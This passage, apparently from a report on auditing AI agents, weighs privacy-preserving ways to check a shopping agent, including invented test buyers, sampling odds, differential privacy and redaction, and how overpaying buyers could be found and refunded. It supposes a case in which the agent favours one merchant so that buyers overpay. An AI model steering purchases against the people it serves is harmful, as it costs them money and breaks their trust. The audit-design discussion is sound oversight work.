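An auditor can avoid using real records by inventing buyers and running the agent for them. This exposes no real buyer's data and lets the auditor control every detail about the buyers. For example, a thousand invented buyers could request the same laptop at the same price, half with addresses in rich areas and half in poor ones. If the agent chose A more often for one half, the addresses would be the likely cause. With real buyers, the two groups would also differ in budgets, past purchases and much else.

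This works only while the auditor can still run the model version in question, and running the agent thousands of times costs money. The test also needs simulated shops, or real shops whose owners accept thousands of visits without a purchase.

The main weakness is that real histories are stranger than invented ones. An auditor might give each invented buyer a budget, an address and three preferences, but not a months-old note based on a misreading of a complaint about a different shop. If a fault depends on something missing from the invented histories, even a million runs won't reveal it.

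Suppose instead that the auditor creates realistic histories, and that the fault affects one history in 1,000. The chance that a test with 300 histories misses it completely is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%.

With 3,000 histories, the chance falls to about 5%. Pooled statistics could make the invented buyers more realistic. If a differentially private count showed that 4% of users had a stored complaint about a merchant, the auditor could give 4% of the invented buyers a complaint too, including some complaints that are wrong.

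### Questions that need an identifiable record

The best protection depends on what the auditor wants to know:

| Protection | A question the auditor could still answer | A question the auditor could not |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | Did the scaffold drop B's offer? | Did a deleted address or budget explain the choice? |
| Consistent placeholders | Did the agent use another customer's data? | Would the model choose A again with the original details? |
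| Summaries | What reasons for passing over cheaper offers are common? | Did a rare fault affect a handful of buyers? |
| Differential privacy | Does the agent favour A across 1,000 users? | Does it favour A for these 20 users? |
| Enclave or on-site query | Do the logs and the merchants' records show the same prices? | What explains an odd case that nobody expected? |
| Invented users | Does sales talk change the agent's choice? | How many real buyers overpaid because of it? |

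An auditor working under any of these protections could not fully explain why one buyer paid 90 euros too much, or determine whether that buyer approved the price. The auditor would need the buyer's identifiable record for both, but the buyer has asked for the investigation and can agree to the use of that record.

Refunds are harder because a differentially private statistic could show that the agent had favoured A, but not which buyers had overpaid. Someone would have to go back to the identifiable logs, find those purchases and contact buyers who had never complained. The deployer could do this without giving the auditor any names, but an intermediary should check that the deployer had found every buyer who overpaid.
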